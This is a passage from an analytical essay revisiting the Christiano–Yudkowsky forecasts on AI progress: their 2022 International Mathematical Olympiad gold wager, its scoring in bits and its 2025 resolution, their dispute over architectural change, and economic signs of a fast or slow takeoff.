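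Competition mathematics has turned out much like that. Christiano had offered to forecast how long AI would take to go from a median high-school student's level to a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems then needed two to three days of computation (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). A year later a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard working from the official wording of the problems, within the contest's 4.5-hour limit.

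OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, traces the same progress through four tests. Top humans need roughly 0.1 minutes per problem on the easiest test, 1 and 10 minutes on the next two, and about 100 minutes on the Olympiad. Passing through all four took years rather than decades, as both men expected. The machines still fell short of the best humans, since about 8% of contestants win gold and the machines could not solve some problems.

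### The Olympiad wager

They managed to put odds on only one disagreement, which was also about the Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and wrote a rule for identifying that problem.

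Christiano first thought that 2025 was totally out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking at old problems and seeing how few a contestant sometimes needs to solve to win a gold.

He scored the wager in bits. If an event happens, the forecaster who thought it more likely gains

credit = log₂(higher probability ÷ lower probability)

A gold medal would therefore earn Yudkowsky log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit. With no gold, Christiano would earn log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. One bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. A reader objected that doubling was far too strong when neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano agreed that doubling was an unreasonable rule for other people to follow.

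In a comment preserved in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the wager, Christiano gave his conditions for conceding. The AI had to solve enough problems completely, with no partial credit. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, a looser condition that Christiano would have given about a 10% chance. The market stood at 45% shortly before the 2025 contest.

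In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores. The blogger Willison records that OpenAI's experimental model scored 35 points out of 42. Gemini got the same score, and each model solved five of the six problems. Olympiad coordinators graded Gemini's answers, but Luong and Lockhart note that the review did not cover the system or the process behind it, so Google DeepMind is the only source for the time limit and the number of attempts. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, "with Paul confirming".

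Christiano had said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Both would rise somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. That is roughly what happened, because the problem both systems missed was one that Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* calls "brutal".

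The AI systems that won were two general language models, which wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem-proving program would get lucky in a year with a low cutoff, which he thought could happen in 10 to 20% of years. He wrote before the contest that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

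But a result that surprises forecasters after four years isn't necessarily a sudden jump. Epoch AI argues that AI systems were already performing at about this level, since Google had announced in May 2025 that Gemini could solve a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad. Somebody following the field that spring would have been much less surprised than somebody relying on a 2021 forecast.

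Christiano also warned at the outset that the wager would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend. By 2025 the field had become crowded, and two companies reached the same score within days of each other, using somewhat different approaches. No small group reached it long before everyone else, as Christiano would expect of an industry, although progress was much faster than he had thought likely. After the result, one reader of his post remarked that they had lost track of which underlying models had led to the disagreement.

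### Architecture

Christiano suggested a weak version of the Turing test, in which a person talks to an AI for an hour to judge whether it is as smart as a human, without trying to work out whether it is a machine. Yudkowsky thought "GPT-6 or its kin" might pass, more by fooling people than by being smart. He predicted that such a model would have at least one major architectural difference from GPT-3. Christiano thought larger networks would be enough, perhaps with a change to the loss function.

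Christiano listed possible changes to find out which ones Yudkowsky considered major. Yudkowsky called layers that solve optimisation problems internally a big change. He was tempted to call a mixture of experts, where only some parts of the network handle each input, a small one, although in another sense it was quite large. Christiano pointed out that by these standards the field was already making more than one big change a year. Yudkowsky replied that big changes are easy to find, but big changes that bring big improvements are much rarer.

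Reasoning models show how hard this is to score. Their developers rely on reinforcement learning, so one could call them a change of training objective, much like the one Christiano allowed for. But his list also included random internal actions trained by reinforcement learning, which loosely resemble what reasoning models do, and Yudkowsky said that change sounded large. Each man could therefore cite reasoning models as support for his view. Companies also publish little about the design of their best models, so outsiders can't simply count the changes.

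Christiano suggested it would be better to ask whether important models stay close to the scaling trend for transformers. New ideas might help as much as using 10 to 100 times the compute, or they might produce systems that scale radically better. Researchers could measure this, but they would need access to the leading models to do it properly. Yudkowsky agreed that his own version was hard to bet on, because any improvement would end up in the next GPT whether or not it made a deep difference.

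### Signs from a later stage

Several of the signs concern events that have not happened. World output would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and it is growing at a small fraction of that rate. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, so slow growth in 2026 is little evidence against his view. Neither man expected an AI to pass a full Turing test with skilled judges before the final stage. Yudkowsky said that if a company were preparing to build a fully self-copying factory, including its mines, chips and solar panels, this would clearly show that the world was developing as Christiano expected. Christiano did expect factories that build factories, but only after the economy had begun to boom, and he thought people would keep mining for a long time because it is cheap.

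Two of Christiano's forecasts could soon test the two views better than any of these. He thought that by the time AI took over improving AI, making and developing computer hardware and software would probably be 10 to 20% of the economy. The four large companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, which is less than 1% of world output. That figure leaves out much of the computing industry, but if AI took over its own development in the next year or two, the economy would probably look more like the one Yudkowsky described.

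Christiano also did not expect AI systems that could run 2020-style machine-learning experiments without human input before world output had doubled in four years. AI may be getting close to this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) found that AI agents could do all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, although the original authors rejected the results. Experiments from 2020 are presumably easier. Christiano allowed that such systems might appear at the start of the four-year doubling, so he would still be right if the boom began soon. If agents master this work and the world economy keeps growing at about 3% a year, he will have been wrong on this point, while the outcome will be consistent with Yudkowsky's view.
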